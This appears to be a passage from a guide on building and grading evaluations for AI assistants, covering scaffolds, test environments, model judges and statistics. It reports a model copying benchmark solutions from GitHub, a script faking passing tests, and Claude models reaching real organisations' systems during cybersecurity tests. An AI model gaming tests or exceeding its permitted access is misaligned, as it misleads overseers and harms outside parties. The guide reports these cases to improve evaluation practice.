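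There is no standard correction for this. The gap between scores from written answers and scores from probabilities with a chat template was 56 points for the Qwen model, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. Which method gives the higher score also varies between models. On RedSage-Bench, Berriche and colleagues found that Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by probabilities and 45.7% by written answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%.

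### The agent scaffold

For agents, the scaffold determines which tools the model has, how much of its earlier work it can see, what happens after an error and when it must stop. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix 500 real problems from open-source Python projects so that the projects' tests pass. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold shifts scores on this benchmark by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

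*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports even wider gaps in the public submissions to that benchmark. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst result was 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared with nine scaffolds, had a gap of 29.8 points. The scaffold doesn't explain all of this, because different teams made the submissions at different times and with different amounts of effort. Even repeat submissions of the same scaffold and model differed by a median of 5.4 points.

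*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) is a controlled experiment that avoids most of these problems. It ran five models in three scaffolds on the same questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants, with predictions fixed in advance. Changing the scaffold moved a single model's accuracy by as much as 28 points. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the test, gained the most from the more structured scaffolds on the harder questions, contrary to the prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold.

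*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the closest test to the invented shop, using simulated retail customers. Three models attempted the same 15 tasks in each of four scaffolds, and only one setting changed between runs. GPT-4o completed ten tasks in its best scaffold and six in its worst. Each model attempted each task only once per scaffold, so chance may explain part of the difference.

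Changing the scaffold does not always change the score much. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that for open-weight models on its coding benchmark, the choice of scaffold changed the cost more than the accuracy. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models, on a scale where higher values mean closer agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, with wide margins of error.

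In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks the scaffold (their "harness") often matters more than the choice among leading models. The SWE-bench submissions don't settle this. Liu and colleagues estimated a range of 37.6 points for scaffolds and 47.9 for models, but they warn against treating either as a causal effect. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ask researchers to name the scaffold beside every agent's score, and the evidence supports doing so whether or not their larger argument is right.

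Someone comparing models can run them all in the same scaffold, though the ranking may differ in another. The shop is testing its own assistant, including the scaffold, so its developers only need to avoid changing the model and the scaffold at the same time.

A change to the harness needs similar care. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. Epoch AI gave the benchmark a new version number, retested the key models and removed the older results from its default graph, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The shop can do the same on a small scale by making a new accepted run whenever the harness changes.

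Several faults can also combine to lower a score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. After Anthropic corrected faults in the grading and the tasks and used a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%.

### Clean and closed environments

An agent can find whatever earlier trials left behind, as Claude did when it read the version history from earlier trials. If three trials share memory and all fail when it runs out, their failures amount to one piece of evidence against the model, not three. Running each trial in a fresh environment with its own resources prevents both problems.

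A model can also find answers on the internet. When Dan and colleagues began revising SWE-Bench Pro, which uses published code, they found that a leading model had copied the official solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Their revised version lets the agent's environment connect only to the model's server and removes the official fixes from the version history.

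Tests should run in an environment the agent has not used. The original SWE-Bench Pro ran its tests in the same environment the agent had just worked in. Dan and colleagues showed that a script could get full marks without fixing anything by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". The revised harness saves the agent's changes to the code, applies them to a fresh copy of the project and runs the tests there.

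Faults in the test environment can also make an agent's correct solution fail. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, and in 247 of these the main fault was in the grading set-up or the environment. One testing tool started as many as 128 parallel processes for small test files and crashed before running any tests. To catch such faults, the team checked that the official solution passed and an empty one failed on every remaining task.

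The shop can run the same check with an assistant that returns an empty reply and calls no tools. That assistant fails all three of the original test cases, as it should.

A mistake about the environment can also harm people outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompts said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew this until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs and found six that had reached real systems. For most of each of these six runs, the model assumed the systems were part of the exercise, though it sometimes recognised that they were real.

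Anthropic described the incidents as closer to a failure of the harness and its operation than of alignment, though it also judged that one model had gone further than it ideally should have. A follow-up from Anthropic covers four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the model to the internet. The July post says that checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner. For the shop, the equivalent is to try to reach the live payment system from inside the test environment and confirm that the attempt fails.

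### Faults in 57 public harnesses

*Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the problems that users report with 57 open-source harnesses. The researchers collected 19,638 reports from GitHub and kept the 16,560 about running evaluations. They checked a language model's labels against their own on a sample, then used the model to sort the reports by stage and cause.

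The largest share, 41.4%, concerned the stage at which a harness connects to its models, datasets and judges. Typical examples were failed logins, changed interfaces and data in an unexpected format. These were the most common causes across all stages:

| Cause | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| A feature that the harness lacks | 24.3% |
| Missing or outdated documentation | 20.3% |
| No check for invalid input, output or state | 17.2% |
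| A wrong calculation | 8.3% |
| A change or failure in outside software | 7.6% |

The shares are based on the number of reports, not their severity, and a request for a missing feature doesn't mean any score was wrong. Wrong calculations are probably more common than 8.3% suggests, because they produce plausible numbers without an error message and so can go unnoticed and unreported. In one library, a measure of how well two image regions overlap left out part of the formula and so calculated something else. A user found the mistake by comparing the results with another implementation. In EleutherAI's framework, the same Llama model scored 0.615 on a set of trivia questions when run with one program and 0.070 with another.

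Only 22.8% of the harnesses can put a margin of uncertainty on a score, and only 8.8% can alert users when a score drops between runs. The shop's twenty-line loop prints every test case whose result has changed, which is a basic form of alert, but it doesn't yet show whether a change is larger than chance would produce.

### A preflight check

A few trials are enough to expose most of the large faults described above. The developers of the invented shop could do the following before each full run:

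1. Print one complete prompt, with the system prompt and tool descriptions, and read it.
2. Grade a known correct result and an empty reply for each test case. The first should pass. If the second passes too, find out why.
3. Run five test cases and look at why each reply ended. If any reached the length limit, raise the limit and try again.
4. Count server errors and unreadable replies separately from wrong answers. Repeat the trials that had server errors.
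5. Compare a few extracted answers with the full replies.
6. Run one test case twice and confirm that the second trial starts with an empty refund table.
7. From inside the test environment, try to reach the internet and the live payment system. Only the model's server should respond.

If a score still changes unexpectedly, the developers can rerun the previously accepted model and scaffold in the current harness. If the old version's score has also changed, the new version isn't the only cause, and the developers can check the harness or the server next.

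That comparison is possible only if the developers know what the earlier settings were. The audit of cybersecurity benchmarks lists nine settings that affect a score, from the prompt template to the treatment of unreadable replies. An agent also needs a record of its scaffold and environment. For the shop, the `settings` saved with each run could look like this:

```
model:        exact name, provider, date of the run
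prompt:       system prompt and template, in full
scaffold:     code version, tool descriptions, maximum turns
generation:   temperature, reasoning mode, token limit,
              stop sequences
environment:  checksum of test_shop.db, fixed date,
              permitted network addresses
extraction:   version of the rule; unreadable reply = fail
grading:      version of the checks
aggregation:  trials per test case, how they become one score
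harness:      code version
counts:       trials, replies at the token limit,
              unreadable replies, server errors
```

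## How should the answers be graded?

A bad grader can spoil the score even if every earlier step worked. Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, with a model judge where code can't decide, and with people sparingly, mainly to check the judge. Code is fast and cheap, and it gives the same trial the same verdict every time. The first five graders in this table are code:

| Grader | Example | How it fails |
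|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The answer is "30" | Rejects "thirty" and "30 days" |
| Tolerant match | The answer contains "23 March" or "March 23" | Rejects "Monday the 23rd", accepts "It won't arrive by 23 March" |
| Schema check | Every refund has an order number and a positive amount | Accepts a well-formed refund for the wrong order |
| Executed tests | A script the model wrote gives the right totals on test data | Accepts faults that the tests don't exercise |
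| Final state | The refund table holds one refund, for order 1077, of 40.00 | Misses what the assistant told the customer |
| Model judge | The reply promises nothing that the policy forbids | Reacts to tone and other irrelevant features |
| Person | The refusal is polite enough for an upset customer | Takes time, tires, and disagrees with other people |

When the assistant takes actions, grading should start with a check of the final state. The invented shop's refund table shows whether the money went out, however the assistant worded its reply. The check is stronger if it compares the whole database before and after the trial and allows only the expected change. Otherwise, an assistant with more tools could issue the right refund, change the customer's address by mistake and still pass.

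Matching rules work well for facts that the customer reads, such as a delivery date. Loosening a rule reduces false failures but allows more false passes. For example, a rule that accepts any answer containing "23" also accepts "23 April" when the correct date is in another month. It helps to keep a few wrong answers with the known correct one and run the rule on all of them whenever the rule changes.

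Most test cases need more than one grader. The shop's `refund-too-late-01` combines a state check with a text match, and both must pass. For tasks with several parts, Anthropic recommends partial credit, because an assistant that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but never issues the refund is better than one that fails immediately. The shop's harness saves the failed checks for each trial, which gives developers the same information without a combined score.

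### Results and steps

Developers often want to check that an agent called particular tools in a particular order. Anthropic found such tests too rigid, because agents regularly reach a good result in ways the designers didn't anticipate. Suppose the kettle case required a call to `look_up_order` followed by a call to `issue_refund`. An assistant that had looked up the order earlier to answer a question about delivery would fail for not repeating the call, even though it issued the correct refund.

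Sometimes the requirement is about the steps, and the result can't show whether the assistant met it. If the shop requires an identity check before any refund, the refund table looks the same with or without the check. Suppose the assistant gains a third tool, `verify_identity`. The grader then has to read the tool calls:

```
for each successful issue_refund call:
    fail unless an earlier verify_identity call
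    succeeded for the customer who placed that order
```

This rule enforces the only order that matters and leaves the assistant free in everything else. It also catches an assistant that verifies the customer after issuing the refund, which a plain list of required tools would miss. Actions that leave no trace in the final state, such as reading another customer's order, need the same kind of check. A safer design is to make `issue_refund` itself reject refunds for unverified customers and keep the grader as a backup.

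### Three graders that were wrong

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the benchmark's developers, attributes Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench to two main causes. Replacing their scaffold with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised the score to 78%. Correcting the grading and the tasks added the other 17 points.

The developers ran each task three times by hand and used the spread of the results to set how far an answer could be from theirs. When the three runs gave identical numbers, the grader allowed no difference, so it rejected answers that differed only in rounding. Anthropic gives the example of a grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. Other tasks had more than one valid reading. The developers checked eight tasks by hand and marked Opus 4.5's answers correct. They removed a ninth task because its data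 were no longer online.

Nobody had noticed these faults when the best agents scored about 20%. Weak agents seldom reach a correct answer by an unexpected method, so the grader has few such answers to wrongly reject. As agents improve, grading errors make up a growing share of the remaining failures. Once agents score close to 100% on a suite, developers should read the transcript of every failed trial before they blame the model.

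In some METR tasks, the grader required more than the stated score, which shows how much a small mismatch at a threshold can matter. The shop's grader would have a similar fault if it tested for `days < 30` when the policy allowed refunds up to 30 days after delivery. An assistant that correctly gave a refund on day 30 would fail.

The third case is less clear-cut. τ2-bench simulates customer service, and in one of its tasks, about booking a flight, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The trial counted as a failure, although Anthropic considers the result better for the customer than the expected one. An airline might still want it counted as a failure. Similarly, if an exchange at the shop restarted the 30-day period, the assistant could exchange the 75-day-old desk and then refund the replacement. The shop's owner would have to decide whether that is good service or an expensive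 mistake, then change either the expected result or the policy.

Wrong passes are harder to find than wrong failures, because people rarely investigate a pass. An earlier benchmark in the same series, τ-bench, counted empty responses as successes.

### How to build a model judge

A model judge is useful when the criterion depends on meaning. No list of phrases could cover every way of promising a customer something the shop doesn't offer. Here is a prompt for that criterion:

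```
Check one reply from a shop's support assistant.

Criterion: the reply promises nothing that the policy forbids.

Policy:        {policy}
Conversation:  {messages so far}
Actions:       {tool calls and their results}
Reply:         {reply}

Examples labelled by staff:
  "I've refunded 40.00 for the kettle."             PASS
  "I'm sure we can make an exception for the desk." FAIL

Give your reason in one or two sentences, then one word:
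PASS, FAIL or UNKNOWN. Answer UNKNOWN if the material
above is not enough to decide.
```

The prompt covers one criterion. Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each dimension of a task, so the shop would check politeness in another call. With separate calls, the shop can also see which criterion a reply failed.

The judge grades each answer pass or fail because a five-point scale would require defining the difference between a 3 and a 4, and people tend to disagree about that. The "unknown" option, which Anthropic also recommends, keeps the judge from making up a verdict when it lacks information. A person should grade the answers marked "unknown". If there are many, the judge's prompt probably leaves out necessary information, such as the results of the tool calls.

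The examples come from staff who have read real replies. Descript, whose agent edits videos, moved from manual grading to model judges in a similar way. Its product team defined the criteria, and people still check the judges periodically.

### Why the criterion changes

People who start labelling replies often find that their criterion needs to change. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this **criteria drift** in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine practitioners use a tool that drafts graders while the user marks outputs as good or bad. The usual task was to pick out named entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets.

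Two participants at first failed any output that contained anything but proper nouns. After reading more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Several participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. One gave an output a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," another said. The study used GPT-4, which is now dated, but its main finding is about people and still applies.

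Revising a criterion doesn't always improve it. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), experts wrote criteria from their own knowledge, then refined and added to them after seeing outputs. The study raises the question of whether they had discovered what they really wanted or had merely reacted to those particular outputs. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool designed on the assumption that such drift in criteria is normal. It derives its scoring rules from the outputs instead of requiring criteria first.

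Standards can also change over months. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a system for generating research ideas that its developers had tuned to one wave of human ratings. To tell whether its ideas had improved by the second wave, they had to correct for changes in the raters' standards.

Suppose the shop's staff have agreed to fail "I'm sure we can make an exception" and then find a reply that says "I'll ask my manager whether we can make an exception". They have to decide whether the second reply is a promise. If they decide it isn't, they should rewrite the criterion and regrade the replies they have already labelled. They should then try the new wording on replies nobody has read yet, to see whether it works beyond the example that prompted it. The labels aren't consistent enough to test a judge against until this is done.

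### What sways a judge

Early model judges often preferred an answer because of its position. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested how far this has changed. Seven language models chose the better of two answers, then chose again after a change that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the answers' order. Swapping changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for the two judges from 2024, but at most 6 for each of the five from 2026, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. These figures exclude the number of verdicts that changed when the same prompt was repeated.

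Tone, citations and padding still affect the 2026 judges. In one part of the study, these judges compared pairs of correct answers and chose the clearer one 94% to 98% of the time. The figure fell to between 77% and 84% after GPT-4-Turbo padded answers or rewrote them in an emotional tone. Some of the changed verdicts may be sound, because an emotional rewrite can also make an answer less clear. Distrusting the citations may also be sound, because they were invented.

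The effect of length depends on the judge and on how researchers measure it. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five judges favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. All five preferred the longer answer when it was more complete. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports almost no relation between length and verdict in 21 judges. That study used natural differences in length between chatbot answers, whereas Lukassen and colleagues tested deliberately padded answers.

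A judge doesn't always grade by the reference answer it is given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes a test in which researchers replaced the reference with a different answer and told judges to follow it. Even strong judges often relied on their prior knowledge instead. If a shop refuses all refunds after 30 days, even for faulty goods, a judge might fail a reply that states this policy correctly because it conflicts with the judge's prior knowledge about refunds.

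Repeating the question won't expose a bias that stays the same each time. Norman and colleagues found that the small model Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time, yet favoured the answer in one position in about 69% of comparisons, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. The remedy is to run each comparison with the answers in both orders.

The shop's judge reads one reply at a time, so position can't affect its grades, but tone can. The developers could take ten replies that staff have failed, rewrite them more warmly without changing their content, and check that the judge still fails them.

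Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, a new type of judge that returns a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text. On unaltered prompts, they were about as accurate as the language-model judges of 2026, which typically cost 37 times as much. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut the accuracy of a typical typed model from 99% to 42%, and swayed the language-model judges to a similar degree. But all eight typed models had a position bias, and five favoured an answer that most people were said to prefer. Neither bias was clear in any of the 2026 language models.

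### How well judges agree with people

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies that report how often a judge agreed with medical experts. The figures range from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. They depend heavily on what counts as agreement. One judge matched at least one expert on 83% of items but matched the majority of experts on only 51%.

High agreement can also be an accident of the data. If 90% of the shop's replies are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time. **Cohen's kappa** corrects for this:

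```
kappa = (agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
```

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept its own pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. For the judge that passes everything, chance agreement is also 90%, so its kappa is 0, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that experts compared in pairs, Norman and colleagues report 85% agreement but a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance explains only part of that gap, since 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78 at the one-in-three chance level they cite. Their agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, which probably explains much of the rest.

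Their results on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers, are more useful for choosing a judge. Kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. A judge that does well on one public benchmark may therefore do badly on the shop's replies.

The choice of human raters also matters. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores with two sets of human ratings for the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so random error doesn't explain the difference. The two groups seem to have valued different things.

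Experts may not agree with each other either. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), two model judges agreed with individual experts at average kappas of 0.59 and 0.55, while pairs of experts agreed at only 0.48. The study warns that this doesn't make the judges better than the experts, because the experts' labels are noisy. The shop should have two staff members label the same 50 replies before it tests any judge. If they often disagree, the criterion needs more work.

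### Correcting the pass rate

Once staff agree on the labels, they can measure the judge's two kinds of error. **Sensitivity** is the share of replies labelled good that the judge passes. **Specificity** is the share of replies labelled bad that the judge fails. The **observed rate** is the share of all replies that the judge passes, and the **true rate** is the share that people would pass if they graded them all.

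The labels for this measurement must be **held out**, meaning nobody has used them to write or adjust the judge's prompt. With 260 labelled replies, the shop could put 10 in the prompt as examples, use 50 to improve its wording and keep 200 for the measurement. Staff shouldn't choose those 200 by the judge's verdict, because if they labelled only replies the judge had failed, they would never see the bad ones it had passed.

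The judge passes most of the good replies and some of the bad ones:

```
observed = true × sensitivity + (1 - true) × (1 - specificity)
```

Rearranging gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to model judges:

```
true = (observed + specificity - 1) / (sensitivity + specificity - 1)
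```

Suppose the shop's judge passes 80% of replies, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70:

```
true = (0.80 + 0.70 - 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 - 1)
     = 0.50 / 0.65
     = 0.77
```

Counting replies confirms this. Out of 1,000 replies, about 769 are good and 231 are bad. The judge passes 731 of the good ones and 69 of the bad ones, for a total of 800.

This judge can also underrate the assistant. If the true rate were 95%, it would report about 92%, because there would be few bad replies to pass by mistake and many good ones to fail. It also shrinks differences, so if the true rate fell 10 points, the observed rate would fall only 6.5.

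The legal benchmark in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) shows the effect on real data. Its judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers, but it accepted only 62.1% of all answers, compared with 72.0% for people, because it failed many correct answers that were less specific than the reference. The published counts give a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97.

### Why the correction widens the uncertainty

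The correction divides by 0.65, which magnifies any chance error in the observed 80%. Sensitivity and specificity are also estimates from a limited number of labels, and they add errors of their own. Lee and colleagues give a formula that includes all three sources:

```
             sqrt( p(1-p)/n + (1-t)²·b(1-b)/B + t²·a(1-a)/G )
std. error = ------------------------------------------------
                              a + b - 1

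p: observed rate        n: replies the judge graded
t: corrected rate
a: sensitivity          G: labelled good replies
b: specificity          B: labelled bad replies
```

Suppose the judge graded 400 separate replies, and staff had labelled 100 good and 100 bad ones. The 95% margin of error (1.96 times the standard error) for the observed 80% is 3.9 points either way. Correcting the result means dividing by 0.65, which raises the margin to 6.0 points. With the uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity included, the corrected result is 77%, give or take about 8.5 points.

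The raw score's narrower margin of error is misleading because it surrounds the wrong number. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with a similar judge, margins around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, while margins around the corrected score did about 95% of the time.

The shop might do better without the judge here. If staff had labelled 200 replies chosen at random and counted the good ones, the margin would have been about 5.8 points. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and found that none would have given a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. A judge did help on AlpacaEval, where judging was easier. Even an imprecise judge can help staff find replies worth reading, and the shop can reuse the judge's measured error rates in later runs if they stay the same.

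### When the error rates change

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this reuse can be unsafe. The correction's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, measures how well the judge separates good answers from bad. At 0, the judge passes both equally often and the formula divides by zero. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models can make the worse model appear better by a margin that looks safe.

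An alternative called PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the judge's verdicts to refine the estimate. It gave steadier estimates than the formula in Fiedler's simulations, but it generally needs fresh labels for every model. Lee and colleagues point out that the method PPI++ is based on gives wrong estimates if the share of good replies in the labelled sample differs from that in the test set. The formula still works in that case, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. It is therefore the better choice for a team that deliberately collects 100 good and 100 bad replies, while a team that labels a random sample of current replies can use either method.

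The judge can change too. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates this by replacing a judge with a smaller model, or by telling the same model to choose the lower score whenever two scores seem to fit. Either change can look like a change in the system being tested. The shop should save the judge's exact model name and prompt with every run. If the judge changes, the developers can run the new one on the replies that staff have already labelled and measure its error rates again. If the assistant's model changes, staff need to label some of its new replies.

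## How much can a few dozen test cases tell?

Even with a perfect grader, a score from a few dozen test cases is a rough estimate. If the invented shop's assistant passes 16 of 20 cases today, it might pass 14 or 18 tomorrow without any change to the system. A different set of 20 cases might also give a different score. Developers can estimate both kinds of variation, which helps them decide which score changes deserve attention.

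### Two sources of noise

The choice of cases is one source of noise. The shop's developers wrote 20 cases, but customers might send thousands of different requests, and another 20 could have been easier or harder. Variation between trials is the other source, because the model may pass a case now and fail it an hour later. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, combines the two in one formula, given here with simpler letters:

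```
variance of the score = (B + W/K) / n

n: number of test cases
K: trials per case
B: variance of the true pass rates between cases
W: variance between trials of the same case, averaged over cases
```

Repeated trials shrink `W/K` but not `B`, because rerunning a case gives no information about cases that aren't in the test set. Only adding cases reduces both terms.

Suppose the true pass rates of the shop's cases are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Then `B` is 1/12 and `W` is 1/6. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the score, depends on the number of cases and trials like this:

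| Cases | Trials per case | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 11.2 points |
| 20 | 3 | 8.3 points |
| 20 | 10 | 7.1 points |
| 20 | Unlimited | 6.5 points |
| 60 | 1 | 6.5 points |

In this example, 60 different cases with one trial each are as informative as 20 cases with endless trials.

It is a mistake to treat 20 cases with three trials each as 60 separate results. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows the effect on simulated data with 20 tasks, each run 20 times. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but counting all 400 runs as separate tasks gave 2.5 points. Adding more runs of the same 20 tasks would have made the second figure even smaller.

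The choice of cases matters only if the score is meant to describe requests outside the suite. If the developers only want to know whether a new version does worse on these 20 cases, they can ignore `B` and make the answer as precise as they like by running more trials.

Verdicts on individual items can vary a lot between runs even when the total score barely changes. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Opus 5 correctly rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one run and 8 of 18 in a repeat. It gave the same verdict both times on only 11 items, and the other seven verdicts changed by chance.

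Developers sometimes try to remove this variation by lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Miller advises against it. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question right every time or wrong every time. `W` falls to zero, but `B` rises from 1/12 to 1/4, and running more trials no longer helps. The test also no longer measures the model at the temperature customers use.

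### When the usual formula gives zero

With one trial per case, the usual standard error of a pass rate is:

```
standard error = sqrt( p(1-p) / n )

p: share of cases that passed
n: number of cases
```

For 16 passes out of 20, the standard error is 8.9 percentage points, and adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval from 62% to 98%. With several trials per case, the developers should first average each case's trials, then divide the standard deviation of those averages by the square root of the number of cases.

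The formula fails near the ends of the scale. If the assistant passes all 20 cases, `p(1-p)` is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if 20 passes proved that the assistant never fails. At 19 passes, the interval extends to 105%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both problems in published results from a 20-question test of tool use. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual formula for large samples.) The bootstrap, a common alternative that resamples the results at random, doesn't help with a perfect score, because every new sample also contains only passes.

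The **Wilson interval** avoids the problem by asking which true pass rates could plausibly have produced the result. For each candidate rate, it calculates the standard error from that rate, not from the observed one. If the true rate were 84%, the standard error for 20 cases would be about 8.2 points, and 1.96 times that is 16 points. A perfect score is therefore just within reach of a true rate of 84%, which becomes the lower end of the interval. The general formula is:

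```
          p + z²/2n  ±  z · sqrt( p(1-p)/n + z²/4n² )
interval = -------------------------------------------
                         1 + z²/n

z: 1.96 for a 95% interval
```

The **Beta posterior** is a Bayesian alternative. It starts from the assumption that every pass rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely, then updates that assumption with the results. After `s` passes and `f` failures, the updated probabilities follow a standard curve called the Beta distribution, with parameters `1 + s` and `1 + f`. The middle 95% of the curve gives the interval. The Python library SciPy can calculate both:

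```
from scipy.stats import binomtest, beta

passes, cases = 20, 20
binomtest(passes, cases).proportion_ci(0.95, "wilson")
    # 0.839 to 1.000
beta(1 + passes, 1 + cases - passes).interval(0.95)
    # 0.839 to 0.999
```

The two methods give nearly the same answer for any result out of 20:

| Passes out of 20 | Usual formula | Wilson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% to 72% | 30% to 70% | 30% to 70% |
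| 16 | 62% to 98% | 58% to 92% | 58% to 92% |
| 19 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

A perfect score on 20 cases is thus compatible with an assistant that fails almost one request in six.

Bowyer and colleagues tested how often such intervals contain the true pass rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100% and, for each one, simulated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Exact calculation under the same assumptions gives about 87.5% for 30 questions, 77% for 10 and 50% for 3. With 3 questions, half of the sets are all passes or all failures, so their intervals have no width and miss the true rate.

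The Wilson and Beta intervals came close to 95% at every size. The test favoured the Beta method, because the simulated rates followed the distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues therefore tried other distributions, such as one in which most models score well. With these, the Beta intervals were somewhat too wide for small samples, which is safer than being too narrow, and the error shrank as the number of questions grew. For a small suite, either method is a better default than the usual formula and takes one line of code.

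Published error bars can also be misleading. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that AI companies often draw bars of one standard error on each side of the score, and many charts don't label them as such. A bar of this length has only about a 68% chance of containing the true value. Doubling its length gives roughly a 95% interval when the sample is large.

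### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Developers usually care less about a new version's exact score than about whether it is better than the old one. That is easier to tell when both versions run on the same cases. The two versions tend to do poorly on the same requests, so an unusually hard set of cases lowers both scores and affects the difference less.

Suppose the shop runs both versions on 50 unrelated cases, with one trial each. The old version passes 38 and the new one passes 44:

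| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 36 | 2 |
| **Old version fails** | 8 | 4 |

The versions agree on 40 cases, which provide no evidence about which one is better. The evidence is in the other ten, where the new version fixed eight failures and broke two cases that used to pass. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The **exact McNemar test** calculates how often ten tosses would split at least as unevenly as eight to two:

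```
8, 9 or 10 fixed:   (45 + 10 + 1) / 1024 = 0.055
8, 9 or 10 broken:  (45 + 10 + 1) / 1024 = 0.055

p = 0.109
```

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 11% of the time. The usual convention requires less than 5%, so the 12-point gain isn't statistically significant. It may still be real, but 50 cases are too few to show it.

The same two scores can be stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how many disagreements lie behind them:

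| Fixed | Broken | Scores | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 38 and 44 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2 | 38 and 44 | 0.109 |
| 12 | 6 | 38 and 44 | 0.238 |

A team that saves only total scores can't tell these situations apart, which is another reason for the harness to store the result of every case.

When there are very few disagreements, even a unanimous result can miss the 5% threshold. Five fixes and no breaks give p = 0.0625. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) had this problem when comparing model judges with human ones on eight or fewer audio clips. A single case can also move a result across the threshold. In a 20-case worked example in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), one method fixes eight cases and breaks one, which gives p = 0.039. A second break would have raised p to 0.109, as in the shop example.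 Reporting the numbers of fixes and breaks along with p is more sensible than treating 5% as a boundary between real and unreal effects.

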